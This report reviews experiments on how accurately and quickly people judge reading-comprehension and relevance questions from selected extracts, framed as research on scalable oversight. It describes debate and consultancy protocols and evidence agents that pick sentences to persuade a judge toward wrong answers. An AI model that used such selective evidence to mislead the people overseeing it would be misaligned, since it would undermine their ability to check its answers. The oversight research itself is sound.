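# How accurately and quickly people judge reading-comprehension answers from selected passages

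## What the experiments measure, and against what baselines

In some reading-comprehension experiments, the person answering questions about a text sees only a few selected sentences, or gets the whole text for too short a time to read it. Researchers then compare that person's accuracy, and sometimes speed, with what people manage when they can read everything. These experiments address a common practical problem. For example, a manager may have to accept or reject an answer about a 200-page contract based on three quoted clauses that seem to support it, because reading the contract would take a day. In this report, a *judge* is whoever picks the answer without having read the whole text. Some experiments use an AI model as the judge. An *extract* is any part of the text that someone selects and shows to the judge.

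Much of the recent work comes from AI safety, where the wider problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), in everyday use this often means one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In the reading-comprehension experiments, a story the judge has not read stands in for what the system knows and its supervisor does not. The comparison is imperfect because the judge lacks only information, while a future system might also reason better than its supervisor. There is little practical experience to learn from so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of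 a leading AI company using scalable-oversight protocols in production.

Three sets of multiple-choice questions recur in these experiments. RACE, from Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), has nearly 98,000 four-option questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, on passages that average 322 words. DREAM, from Sun, Yu and colleagues (2019), has 10,197 three-option questions on 6,444 short dialogues, also from exams for Chinese learners of English. QuALITY, from Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), has the longest passages, at about 5,000 tokens (word-like units) each, mostly science fiction stories. Paid writers read the whole texts and wrote four-option questions on them. About half of the questions are labelled HARD because most people who had only 45 seconds with the text got them wrong.

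### Three designs that are easy to confuse

In the simplest design, judges see extracts instead of the full text. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) showed judges only a question, its answer options and a handful of sentences from a RACE or DREAM passage. Programs called evidence agents picked the sentences, looking for those most likely to convince a reader of one assigned answer. Because judges can rely only on the extracts and whatever the question itself gives away, this design can show whether a selection carries enough information to answer. It is less useful for explaining why judges do badly. The program may have picked the wrong sentences, or the right sentences may be hard to interpret without their surroundings.

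In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a full QuALITY story. Some judges had only the story. Others also saw snippets, passages of at most 250 characters that a human writer had selected to support one answer, and could click on a snippet to jump to its place in the story. The difference between these groups measures what snippets add to skimming and keyword search. This is narrower than the benefit of snippets to someone without the story, because a judge who finds the key paragraph by searching no longer needs the snippet. A high score also doesn't show that the snippets were sufficient, since judges may have found the answer elsewhere in the story.

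Extracts can also reach the judge inside arguments from experts who have read the story, which the judge never sees. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human experts and human judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI experts with both human and AI judges. Either two experts argue for opposing answers (debate), or a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time (consultancy). Both teams used software to mark *verified quotes*, which match the story word for word. Khan and colleagues think this is essential, because an expert defending a wrong answer could otherwise invent a story in which that answer is right. This design comes closest to the oversight problem, because the people or programs choosing the extracts have an interest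 in the outcome. However, the judge reads arguments as well as quotes, so measuring how much the quotes contribute to accuracy would require another group of judges who see only the quotes.

Two experiments can measure very different benefits from equally good extracts if they use different baselines. Equally good selection might produce a gain of a few percentage points over a judge who is searching the story and a gain of twenty points over a judge who has no story.

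### Floor, ceiling and retained gain

An accuracy figure means little without a lower and an upper reference point. The lowest is chance, the score from random guessing, which is 25% with four options, 33% with three and 50% with two. Judges sometimes see fewer options than the original questions had. Parrish and colleagues, Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues all cut QuALITY's four options down to the correct answer and one strong *distractor*, a wrong option written to look plausible. A score of 70% is therefore a much weaker result in their experiments than it would be on the original questions.

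The *no-text floor* is judges' accuracy when they see only the question and the options. It is usually above chance, because common sense and the wording of the options help people guess the answer. Perez and colleagues measured it at 52.5% on RACE, more than double the chance level, and at 43.3% on DREAM. Part of the RACE figure seems to come from how the exam questions are written. In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to answer without the passage. It got 47.1% of RACE questions right, but only 37.2% of the questions that Berzak and colleagues had written with stricter rules for the wrong options.

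For the long stories, the baseline is less settled. Khan and colleagues found that human judges who saw only the question and two options were right 60% of the time. Michael and colleagues instead asked judges for their starting probabilities, which lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. These findings may be compatible, because the two teams filtered QuALITY's questions differently and a person who reports being almost undecided can still lean toward the right answer more often than not. But the choice of baseline affects the calculated improvement, and a measured accuracy is safer to use than a stated probability or an assumed 50%.

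At the other end is the *full-text ceiling*, the accuracy of people who can read the whole text without a time limit. It falls short of 100% because readers slip and because some questions are faulty. With both reference points in hand, one can ask what share of the possible improvement judges reach with extracts alone. This is the *retained gain*:

retained gain = (accuracy with extracts − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

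In an invented example, judges score 50% with no text, 70% with extracts and 80% with the full text. The full text adds 30 points to the no-text score and the extracts add 20, so the retained gain is 67%. Dividing 70 by 80 gives 87.5%, but judges who saw no text would get 62.5% by the same calculation. Perez and colleagues summarise their results with this plain ratio, which overstates how much extracts help whenever judges score high without any text.

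Machine-learning researchers call the same fraction "performance gap recovered". In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong AI models on the error-prone labels of weaker ones. They defined the term as the share of the gap between the weak model's score and the strong model's best score that this training closed. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula in the form above, with the weak model as the floor. A value of 0 means no improvement on the floor, and 1 means reaching the ceiling. The value can also fall outside that range. For example, misleading extracts could push judges below the floor and make it negative.

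The ceiling is as open to doubt as the floor. For RACE alone, there are at least four published figures to choose from. Lai and colleagues put the human ceiling at 94.5%, but that is the share of questions they considered valid when they checked them by hand, not a score achieved by readers. Their crowdworkers scored 73.3%. Perez and colleagues' workers scored 82.3% with the full passage, and Berzak and colleagues' readers scored 84.7% in a laboratory. The table applies each ceiling to a hypothetical judge who scores 70% with extracts, against the measured floor of 52.5%.

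| Where the RACE ceiling comes from | Ceiling | Retained gain at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, Lai and colleagues | 73.3% | 84% |
| Crowdworkers, Perez and colleagues | 82.3% | 59% |
| Laboratory readers, Berzak and colleagues | 84.7% | 54% |
| Share of valid questions, Lai and colleagues | 94.5% | 42% |

The same score can look excellent or mediocre depending on the baseline it is compared with. The most defensible ceiling is the accuracy of the same kind of judges answering the same questions for the same pay, which is 82.3% in Perez and colleagues' experiment. Faulty questions also distort this comparison less, because they lower both the ceiling and the extract score.

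Khan and colleagues did not test human judges with the full story. For a ceiling, they used the 89% human accuracy that QuALITY reports on HARD questions. Pang and colleagues got that figure from the majority vote of three readers on four-option questions, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges worked alone and had two options. A majority vote usually beats a single reader, so the figure could be too high. But two options make the task easier, which suggests it is too low. Khan and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because they kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Any retained gain computed from it is a rough estimate.

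When an experiment adds extracts to an open text, the comparison group can read the text too. Parrish and colleagues' comparison group had the story for 90 seconds, so its accuracy is a time-limited baseline and will normally be above the no-text floor. If the formula used this baseline as the floor, it would instead measure how much of the gap between hurried and unhurried reading the extracts close.

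Small samples also add noise. If 100 questions each get one answer and 70% are right, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. With a 30-point gap between floor and ceiling, that is a standard error of about 15 points in retained gain, before counting any error in the floor and ceiling. Perez and colleagues used 100 questions per question set with five answers to each, which reduces the noise somewhat, but differences of a few points in retained gain still deserve little weight.

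### What "time saved" can mean

Claims about speed rest on three different quantities, the most direct of which is measured time. In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, judges took a median of 69 seconds after opening the story when they had the story alone, 54 seconds with snippets added, and 57 seconds with snippets and written arguments. The median was therefore 15 seconds, or about a fifth, lower with snippets. But the judges with the story alone were skimming a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, by Bowman and colleagues' estimate, so the difference is a saving over a hurried search and doesn't directly measure the saving over reading the story.

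Other researchers instead measure how much text judges read. Perez and colleagues' judges saw on average 3.3 of a passage's 18.2 sentences on RACE and 2.4 of 12.2 on DREAM, or roughly 20%. Reading 20% of the text does not necessarily save 80% of the time, because judges still have to read the question and weigh the options, and they may need to reread a sentence shown without its context. The time saved also depends on the length of the text. At the reading speed implied by Bowman and colleagues' estimate, an entire RACE passage takes one to two minutes, so skipping four-fifths of it saves less than two minutes, while skipping the same share of a QuALITY story would save 12 to 24 minutes. The amount of reading also depends on which text is counted. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the experts could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round, yet sessions ran to about 1,000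 words because the judge also read arguments.

Some experiments impose a time limit, such as QuALITY's 45 seconds or Parrish and colleagues' 90 seconds. Because the limit is a condition of the test, meeting it supports a claim about time saved only if accuracy holds up. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes per QuALITY question, at most a third of the normal reading time, and those working without an AI assistant scored 48.6%, against a published ceiling of 93.5%. That doesn't count as saving ten minutes or more, since people also lost much of their accuracy. Limits also change how people work, and Parrish and colleagues concede that theirs makes the task more artificial than they would like. Michael and colleagues set no time limit and instead deducted a small amount from the judge's score for every extra round, which rewards brevity without fixing how long a decision should take.

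None of these quantities includes the work of choosing the extracts. Parrish and colleagues estimated that their writers needed about an hour per story to select snippets and write arguments for some 14 questions. A program could do most of that work, but when people select the snippets, they have to put in time so that the judge can save it. The time saved also depends on the number of questions per text. Pang and colleagues' untimed readers took 50 to 60 minutes to read a story, answer 20 questions and rate each one, or three minutes or less per question. Working from extracts could save a judge most of the reading time if there is only one answer to check, but at most three minutes per answer if there are twenty on the same story.

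## Answering short exam questions from a few selected sentences

People who answer exam questions from a few selected sentences lose some accuracy but keep most of the benefit of reading the whole passage. The best evidence comes from Perez and colleagues, who measured accuracy with no text, with extracts and with the full passage in one experiment. Judges who saw about a fifth of each passage scored roughly nine percentage points below judges who saw all of it. It is less clear how much the evidence agents that chose the sentences helped, because much simpler selection methods did about as well.

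### How an evidence agent chooses sentences

Perez and colleagues first trained a judge model to answer the exam questions. Given the passage's sentences S, a question Q and its options A, the model assigns each option i a probability, p(i | S, Q, A), and training raises the probability of the right option. The team then assigned one evidence agent to every option, right or wrong. Each agent looks for the sentences that maximize the probability of its option when the judge model is given only those sentences from the passage.

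Finding the best possible set would mean trying every combination, and an 18-sentence passage has 816 different sets of three. The agents therefore work greedily, adding one sentence at a time. At step t, the agent for option i adds the sentence

e(i,t) = argmax over s in S of p(i | E(i,t−1) ∪ {s}, Q, A)

Here E(i,t−1) is the set of sentences the agent has already chosen, which starts empty. The agent tries each sentence s of the passage alongside these and keeps the one that gives its option the highest probability, which is what "argmax" means. Choosing three sentences this way takes 54 trials instead of the 816 needed to try every set of three. In the tests with people, each agent chose only one sentence, so this greedy method gave the same result as an exhaustive search.

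A search agent carries out this procedure by running the judge model once for every candidate sentence. A learned agent is a second model that predicts the outcome without running the judge model. Perez and colleagues trained three versions. The first predicts which sentence a search would pick, the second predicts the probability p(i) that the judge model would give after each possible addition, and the third predicts the change in that probability. None of them needs an answer key for its own training, because each only learns to predict the effect of added sentences on the judge model's output.

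Prediction may have an advantage over search, which finds any sentence that influences the judge model, including those that do so for no good reason. In a passage about the Yueyang Tower in China, search agents found sentences that led the judge model to accept two false former names for the tower, although neither sentence is evidence for the name. A learned agent is less likely to predict such flukes, so people are less likely to be shown a useless sentence.

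The judge models varied a lot in ability. Two were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, and the better one answered 69.4% of RACE questions correctly from the full passage. Berzak and colleagues measured 82.9% for RoBERTa a year later, and current models are far stronger. Other judge models only compared wording and scored 30% to 33% on RACE. One used TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rarer words more weight, and another used fastText, which represents words as vectors so that related words count as similar. A search agent built on one of these word-comparison models picks the sentence whose wording is closest to its option, or to the question and option together.

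One RACE question about a passage on fire asks what causes many big fires. The options are cigarettes, fires starting on their own, dry grass and people's carelessness. The passage's author blames carelessness for many big fires and gives two examples, a lighted cigarette thrown from a car or train and a broken bottle lying on dry grass. The author also explains that hay can rot, heat up and start burning by itself. Each agent found a sentence that, on its own, led the judge model to choose that agent's option. People who read only one of the four sentences also chose the option it supported. People who read all four together, without the rest of the passage, chose carelessness, the right answer. Reading the sentences together makes it easier to see that the cigarette and the bottle are examples of carelessness and not rival explanations.

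### One sentence in support of one option

In the first human test, paid online workers saw a question, its options and one sentence that an agent had chosen to support one of the options. Perez and colleagues took 100 test questions from each dataset and collected five answers for each question and supported option, for a total of 2,000 answers per agent on RACE and 1,500 on DREAM. They screened out workers who did badly on sample tasks and paid a bonus for above-average accuracy. For comparison, three people chose the strongest supporting sentence for each option.

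On RACE, the most persuasive agent was the learned agent that predicts p(i). When it supported the right option, people chose that option 74.6% of the time, compared with 52.5% when they saw no sentence. When it supported a wrong option, they chose that option 31.1% of the time, compared with 15.8%. The results for sentences chosen by hand were almost the same, at 75.1% for right options and 30.4% for wrong ones. On DREAM, the most persuasive agent overall was a search agent using the larger BERT model. People chose the option it supported 79.4% of the time when that option was right, up from 43.3%, and 38.7% of the time when it was wrong, up from 28.4%.

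Right answers are easier to support than wrong ones, which helps when extracts are used to check answers. On RACE, selected sentences raised the share of people choosing the right option by 22 points and a wrong option by 15. But the wrong option started much lower, so a well-chosen sentence doubled its share. A judge who sees only the evidence for one answer has no protection against being misled this way, and the judge model had none either. In one DREAM dialogue, agents found three sentences that each made the BERT judge more than 99% confident in a different answer.

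The size of the advantage for right answers also depends on the questions. Teachers wrote the wrong options in RACE and DREAM to be plausible, so the passage often contains something that seems to support them. In early trials on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are short spans of a passage, Perez and colleagues found that agents could convince the judge model only when they supported the right answer. Someone checking an AI answer may face either situation, since a fabricated date will usually have no support in the source, while a misreading of a contract clause may have plenty.

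### One sentence in support of every option

In the second test, judges saw the sentences for all the options at once, in passage order, but not which agent had chosen which sentence. Each agent chose one sentence, and all chose simultaneously, so no agent could respond to another's choice. Agents sometimes picked the same sentence, so judges saw an average of 3.3 sentences for the four RACE options and 2.4 for the three DREAM options.

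With the best agent for each set, judges scored 73.2% on RACE and 83.8% on DREAM. With the whole passage, they scored 82.3% and 93.0%. Perez and colleagues describe this as keeping 90% of human accuracy, which is the plain ratio of the two scores (89% on RACE and 90% on DREAM). The retained gain is lower:

RACE: (73.2 − 52.5) / (82.3 − 52.5) = 20.7 / 29.8 ≈ 69%

DREAM: (83.8 − 43.3) / (93.0 − 43.3) = 40.5 / 49.7 ≈ 81%

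RACE and DREAM look equally good by the plain ratio, and both lose about nine points, but the extracts helped more on DREAM, where judges could guess much less from the options alone. One RACE question in the paper asks which of four statements about deserts is not true, and the correct choice is that nothing lives in them. Sweeping statements are often false, so judges can guess the answer from the wording alone, and the BERT judge chose it whichever sentence a search agent supplied.

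The table compares the agents with other ways of choosing a similar amount of text. The retained gains and averages are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Sentences shown | RACE accuracy | RACE retained gain | DREAM accuracy | DREAM retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 0% | 43.3% | 0% |
| Opening sentences of the passage | 61.8% | 31% | 68.5% | 51% |
| Closest to the question (fastText) | 69.7% | 58% | 79.1% | 72% |
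| Closest to each option (fastText) | 73.2% | 69% | 77.3% | 68% |
| Search agent with the smaller BERT | 69.9% | 58% | 83.8% | 81% |
| Average of all eight agents | 69.8% | 58% | 77.8% | 69% |
| Chosen by people | 73.5% | 70% | 82.3% | 78% |
| Whole passage | 82.3% | 100% | 93.0% | 100% |

Averaged over the eight agents, people chose the right option on RACE 71.7% of the time when they saw only the sentence supporting it, and 69.8% of the time when they also saw the sentences supporting the wrong options. On DREAM, the figures were 76.7% and 77.8%. Evidence for the wrong answers therefore did little net harm to accuracy. This matters in practice because showing a judge only the evidence for the right answer requires already knowing which answer is right. The result also suggests that people remain less accurate than with the full passage mostly because a single supporting sentence leaves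 out information, and less because the competing sentences distract them.

### How much of the result belongs to the agents

Judges scored 73.5% on RACE and 82.3% on DREAM when they saw sentences that people chose by hand, within two points of their scores with the best agent's sentences on each set. The best agents therefore selected sentences about as well as careful people did, which suggests that a better selector would have gained little under the same sentence limit.

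The limit was probably too tight for many questions. In *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) had two annotators mark the evidence for 500 of RACE's easier, middle-school questions. The annotators marked at least two sentences for 65.2% of the questions. For another 10.8%, at least one annotator marked nothing, because the answer depended on the whole passage or on outside knowledge. Trivia questions need less text. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) examined a sample of questions from TriviaQA, whose documents average 488 sentences, and found that one or two sentences were enough for 95% of the questions that the document could answer. The amount of text a judge needs seems to depend more on the kind of question than on the length of the document.

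The evidence that more elaborate agents work better is weak. On RACE, the top score of 73.2% came from two agents that only matched the wording of sentences to the wording of each option, one with TF-IDF and one with fastText. The BERT-based agents scored between 65.7% and 72.4%. An even simpler method, which ignored the options and picked the sentences closest to the question, scored 69.7% on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM. That is about the same as the average evidence agent on RACE and slightly better on DREAM. So selecting sentences to support each answer isn't clearly better than an ordinary text search. Relevance of some kind does seem to matter, because scores were much lower with the opening sentences of the passage than with either method.

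Perez and colleagues tested eight agents on each set, and the headline figures are the top agent's scores on the same 100 questions used to identify it, so some of its lead is likely to be luck. A rough correction is to choose the best agent on one set and use its score on the other. The best agent on DREAM retains 58% of the gain on RACE, compared with the headline 69%. The two agents that tied for best on RACE retain 68% on DREAM, compared with 81%. This may overcorrect, because written passages and spoken dialogues could really favour different methods. Even so, about 60% for RACE and 70% for DREAM are a fairer guide to what someone would get from an agent chosen in advance.

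Sampling error also leaves the ranking of the methods uncertain, but the broad finding that extracts recover most of the benefit of having the passage is secure. A 73% score here has a standard error of 2 to 4.4 points, depending on how closely the five answers to each question agree, and most of the differences between agents are too small to distinguish from sampling error. The gap of about 30 points on RACE between having the passage and not having it is much larger, as is the gain of about 20 points from extracts.

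The floor on RACE, meaning accuracy without the passage, is uncertain. Berzak and colleagues gave 648 RACE questions without the passage to crowdworkers, who scored 39.3%, 13 points below Perez and colleagues' floor. With the passage, the crowdworkers scored 74.8%, which is also lower than Perez and colleagues' result. Perez and colleagues may have recruited better workers or drawn an easier sample of questions, and questions that are easier to guess leave less room for extracts to help. With a floor of 39.3% and nothing else changed, the retained gain on RACE would be 79% instead of 69%. Some questions are also faulty. For 18.3% of RACE questions, all three of Berzak and colleagues' reviewers agreed that there was no single correct answer, so neither extracts nor the full passage can reliably help with those.

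The experiment shows only that judges had less text to read, not that they answered faster. Perez and colleagues must have kept some record of time, because they discarded the answers of workers who finished much faster than the rest, but they report no reading times. *Structsum Generation for Faster Text Comprehension* (2024) timed people using a different kind of aid on short texts. Those who could use a machine-made table answered questions about 43% faster than those with only the text, and mind maps cut the time by about 32%. Accuracy stayed much the same. These aids reorganise the content instead of quoting it, so the figures don't transfer directly to extracts, but they make it plausible that a shorter display saves a noticeable share of the time even when the original is only about eight sentences long.

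### Later studies in which extracts replaced the passage

Several later experiments also took the full text away from readers. None compared scores with no text, with extracts and with the full text on the same questions and the same kind of display, so they can't show exactly how much of the full text's benefit the extracts provide. They are more useful for showing when a small selection is enough and what people do when it isn't.

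*PALRACE* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used the most extreme selection, at most five words per question. It took 800 high-school questions from RACE, and two graduate students checked that each had a correct answer that was hard to guess. Chinese students then read each question and its passage, without the answer options, and marked up to five words they thought most relevant. At least a week later, the students answered the questions with only the marked words visible and all other letters in the passage replaced by "z". They got 73.4% right. A separate group that saw the whole passage averaged 77.9% on the same questions, with each question type weighted by its number of questions.

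Students lost 4.5 points when they read only five words, half the nine-point loss in Perez and colleagues' experiment. For any floor between chance and 52.5%, the retained gain would be between 82% and 91%. But the students had an advantage that a real judge would lack, because they had already read half of the passages when marking the words. Their bonus depended on how well they later answered, so they had good reason to choose words that would help them remember the passage. The published average combines questions on the passages they had marked with questions on those their partners had marked. The masked text also kept its layout, so students could see where each word appeared in the passage.

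The loss varied a lot with the type of question. On questions about a particular fact, cause or inference, average accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 76.4%. On questions about the theme, title or purpose of the whole passage, it fell from 78.8% to 67.8%. Mostly different students answered each type, but the procedure was the same, so the advantage of having read half of the passages applied to both types. A few words can be enough to point to a fact, but they give a poor overall impression of a passage. Wang and colleagues' annotators also had trouble marking evidence sentences for questions about the whole passage.

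People judged answers much less accurately from extracts chosen by a program than from extracts chosen by other people in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020). The program was designed to show what a text classifier relies on, and the experiment tested whether its extracts were also enough for people. Three workers judged whether each of 100 answers to questions from the MultiRC dataset was true or false. They saw only an extract of roughly a fifth of the passage, and passages average about 300 words. The majority was right 87% of the time with extracts marked by people, 69% with the program's best extracts, and 65% with a random continuous stretch of the same length. The four-point difference between the program's extracts and the random ones is well within chance for 100 items, so the program's selection may be no better than random.

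This is compatible with the near-tie between people and programs in Perez and colleagues' experiment. MultiRC's questions are meant to require several sentences, and a single block of text is likely to miss one of them. Jain and colleagues' program was also meant to preserve a classifier's accuracy, while the evidence agents gave every answer option its own sentence. Still, Jain and colleagues' result suggests that not every relevance score will produce an extract that people can use. The workers' confidence was little help in identifying bad extracts. On a four-point scale, it averaged 2.78 with the program's best extracts, 2.85 with the random stretches, and 2.90 with extracts from an older program, even though the majority was right only 57% of the time with the older program's extracts.

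The same problem appears when people must accept or reject an AI system's answer, which is closer to everyday use. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested this with more than 500 people, using factual questions that users had typed into Google. Half of the system's answers were right. Some participants saw or heard a single Wikipedia sentence containing the proposed answer, and others got a passage of about 100 words. Extracts helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but also often led them to accept wrong answers. On screen, the longer passage worked better than the single sentence, but it worked worse when a voice read the text aloud. The researchers had removed questions where the system was right but its extract failed to justify the answer, so the extracts were somewhat better than those the system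 would normally supply.

Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, isolated the effect of a missing piece of evidence, using questions that require two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. One question asks for the non-Swedish actress in a film, and the system wrongly answers Alicia Vikander. The paragraph about the film confirms that she appears in it, but a reader needs the second paragraph to learn that she is Swedish. Participants who saw only the first paragraph accepted 61% of the system's wrong answers, while those who saw both accepted 47%. Both groups accepted almost 90% of the correct answers.

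Participants shown one paragraph made the correct decision 73% of the time, barely better than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every answer, since 70% of the answers were correct by design. Adding a second paragraph raised accuracy to 77%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and made people more confident even when they were wrong. People often failed to notice when the evidence was incomplete. Better selection can fix that problem, but it can't stop people from accepting wrong answers when the evidence is complete, which they did nearly half the time.

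One possible remedy is to let judges ask for more text and say when they can't decide. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, tried both with five computer science students and 100 factual claims. In one condition, the students saw a fixed set of sentences selected by a language model. In the other, GPT-4o ranked all the candidate sentences, and students revealed them one at a time until they felt ready to decide. GPT-4o chose each sentence based on the ones before it, much as a greedy evidence agent does, but it selected evidence about the claim rather than evidence for one side.

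With the ranked list, students reached the correct verdict on 94% of claims after reading an average of 2.48 sentences. With the fixed selection, they reached it on 74% after reading 3.85. Almost all of the difference came from claims they left undecided, which made up 5% with the ranked list and 23% with the fixed selection. They judged only 1% and 3% of claims incorrectly. Unlike Goyal and colleagues' participants, these students mostly recognised when they had too little information to decide. The explicit "can't decide" option may have helped, as may the simpler claims and the students' background.

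The comparison favours the ranked list in one respect, because students using it could keep reading until they had seen every candidate sentence, while those with the fixed selection could not get more. This is also the practical advantage of ranking, since the judge can read further if the selector misses something. The result may not carry over to harder material. Alt and colleagues kept only claims for which the candidates were known to contain enough evidence, and the shortest sufficient set averaged only 1.88 sentences. In a separate test without human readers, GPT-4o's ranking was much less efficient for claims that needed three or more sentences. The study also counted sentences rather than minutes, and pausing to decide after each sentence takes time.

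## How much time extracts save in summarisation and document review

Perez and colleagues counted the sentences their judges read but did not time the judges. The best timings come from research on automatic summaries and on document review, which means finding every document on a subject in a large collection, as lawyers do before a trial. In most of these experiments, people working from extracts took 40% to 65% less time per decision. They also made more mistakes, mainly by overlooking relevant documents. Nearly all the decisions were about whether an article fits a topic, which usually requires reading less of the text than answering a question about it.

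### Sorting news articles by topic

SUMMAC was a US government evaluation of sixteen summarisation programs, completed in May 1998. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) reports results from 51 professional information analysts, who each worked for 16 to 20 hours. The documents were newspaper articles of 300 to 2,700 words. Most of the programs copied passages from the article, so their summaries were extracts.

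In the main task, 21 analysts read a description of a topic and decided whether an article was relevant to it. They saw the full article, an extract of at most 10% of its length, an extract whose length the program chose, or the opening 10% of the article. Mani and colleagues compared these decisions with relevance labels that other assessors had given the full articles. They measured accuracy with the F-score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of articles an analyst called relevant that really were relevant with the share of all relevant articles that the analyst found.

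Analysts took an average of 58.9 seconds with the full article and had an F-score of 0.67. With extracts of unrestricted length, they took 33.1 seconds and scored 0.64. The US standards agency's summary of the results, NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference*, reports a time saving of 50%, but these averages give 44%. The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the test could detect only differences of about 0.10 or more, partly because each analyst saw just 20 of 1,000 articles in full. The extracts may therefore have reduced accuracy by a few points.

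Shorter extracts saved more time but reduced accuracy. With the 10% extracts, analysts took 19.8 seconds and their score fell significantly, to 0.53. With the opening 10% of the article, they took about as long but scored only 0.42. Selecting passages therefore worked much better than taking the start of the article, as it did on RACE and DREAM.

People often quote the result as applying to summaries "as short as 17%" of the article, but that figure appears to be the low end of a range. Extracts from the two most accurate programs averaged 25% and 30% of the article's length.

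Removing nine-tenths of an article reduced decision time by only two-thirds, presumably because analysts still had to think about the topic and decide. The analysts with full articles also can't have read all of them closely, because 59 seconds is barely enough to read the shortest. As in the long-story snippet experiment, much of the time saved was relative to skimming the full text rather than reading it closely.

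In a second task, extracts didn't always save time. 24 analysts assigned each article to one of five topics or to none, using extracts that programs had selected without being given the topics. Analysts took 43.1 seconds with the full article and 25.5 seconds with a 10% extract, a saving of 41%. Their F-score fell from 0.50 to 0.43, again not a significant difference. With the longer extracts they took 43.2 seconds, no faster than with the full article. Perhaps a longer general extract contained about as much text as they would have skimmed in the article.

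People often disagreed about relevance even when they had the full text. When 14 analysts judged the same full articles for the main task, pairs agreed 69% of the time on average, and all 14 agreed on only 17% of articles. This disagreement makes it harder to detect any loss of accuracy from using extracts.

### Time per correct judgment

Dividing the average time per judgment by the share of judgments that are correct gives the time spent per correct judgment, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. In SUMMAC's main task, analysts with the full article were right 66% of the time, so they spent 58.9 / 0.66 = 89 seconds per correct judgment. With extracts of unrestricted length, they were right 63% of the time and spent 33.1 / 0.63 = 53 seconds per correct judgment.

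This measure is seriously flawed because it rewards fast guessing. About 64% of the articles that analysts saw in full were relevant. Someone who called every article relevant without reading any would be right 64% of the time, almost as often as the analysts. At one second per article, that person would take only 1.6 seconds per correct judgment. The F-score doesn't solve the problem, since this person would score about 0.78, well above the analysts' 0.67.

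A simple way to correct for guessing is to subtract the share of irrelevant articles that analysts called relevant from the share of relevant articles that they called relevant. For full articles, this is 59% − 22% = 37%. Someone who calls everything relevant scores zero. If analysts either knew the answer or guessed, and guessed "relevant" equally often for both kinds of article, the difference is the share of articles for which they knew the answer. Dividing the time per judgment by this share gives the time per judgment made without guessing.

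The table applies both calculations to Mani and colleagues' published averages. The last column is approximate because the underlying shares are rounded.

| Text shown | Seconds per judgment | Correct | Seconds per correct judgment | Seconds per correct judgment, excluding guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 58.9 | 66% | 89 | 160 |
| Extract, length chosen by the program | 33.1 | 63% | 53 | 100 |
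| Extract, at most 10% | 19.8 | 58% | 34 | 80 |
| Opening 10% | 23.2 | 53% | 44 | 130 |

Extracts still save time after the correction, but less of it. The 10% extracts save about half the time instead of two-thirds, and the longer ones save 37% instead of 44%. The opening 10% loses most of its apparent advantage, because analysts judged it quickly but learned little from it.

By this measure, the 10% extracts are the best choice, even though analysts were clearly less accurate with them than with the longer ones. They suit a reviewer who has too little time for every document and can use the saved minutes to judge more documents, but they are less suitable for checking a single important answer, when avoiding a wrong decision may matter far more than saving half a minute.

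### One paragraph per article

In document review, working faster makes up for some errors. *Increasing the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval* (Zhang, 2019) gives the full account of an experiment first published in *Effective User Interaction for High-Recall Retrieval* (2018). Fifty participants, recruited mainly through student mailing lists, had an hour per topic to find as many relevant articles as they could among 1.8 million from the *New York Times*. A program chose each article to show next and learned from every judgment. In one version, participants saw only the title, the date and the paragraph, out of an average of 16.7 per article, that the program rated most likely to be relevant. In another version, they could also open the full article.

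Participants took an average of 22.7 seconds per judgment (95% CI 18.6 to 26.8) with the paragraph alone and 56.8 seconds (95% CI 45.0 to 68.6) when they could open the article. Restricting them to the paragraph therefore cut the time by 60%. In a separate task without a time limit, participants averaged 50.0 seconds to judge a full article, close to the SUMMAC figure from two decades earlier.

In an hour, participants found 42.3 relevant articles with paragraphs alone and 26.5 with the option to open the article, according to labels from NIST's assessors. These are 27% and 20% of all the relevant articles, averaged over topics. Zhang pooled these results with those from two other versions that included a search engine, and the advantage of paragraphs alone was statistically significant on both measures.

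With paragraphs alone, participants worked two and a half times as fast as when they could open the article, but found only 60% more relevant articles. This is partly because relevant articles become scarcer as a search goes on, and partly because participants missed more of the ones they saw. With paragraphs alone, the program showed them an average of 58.7 relevant articles, of which they recognised 72%. With the option to open the article, it showed them 33.1, of which they recognised 80%. Part of this gap in recognition may arise because faster participants reached more doubtful cases. Participants also did worse with paragraphs alone on a standard measure of how well people tell relevant from irrelevant articles, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

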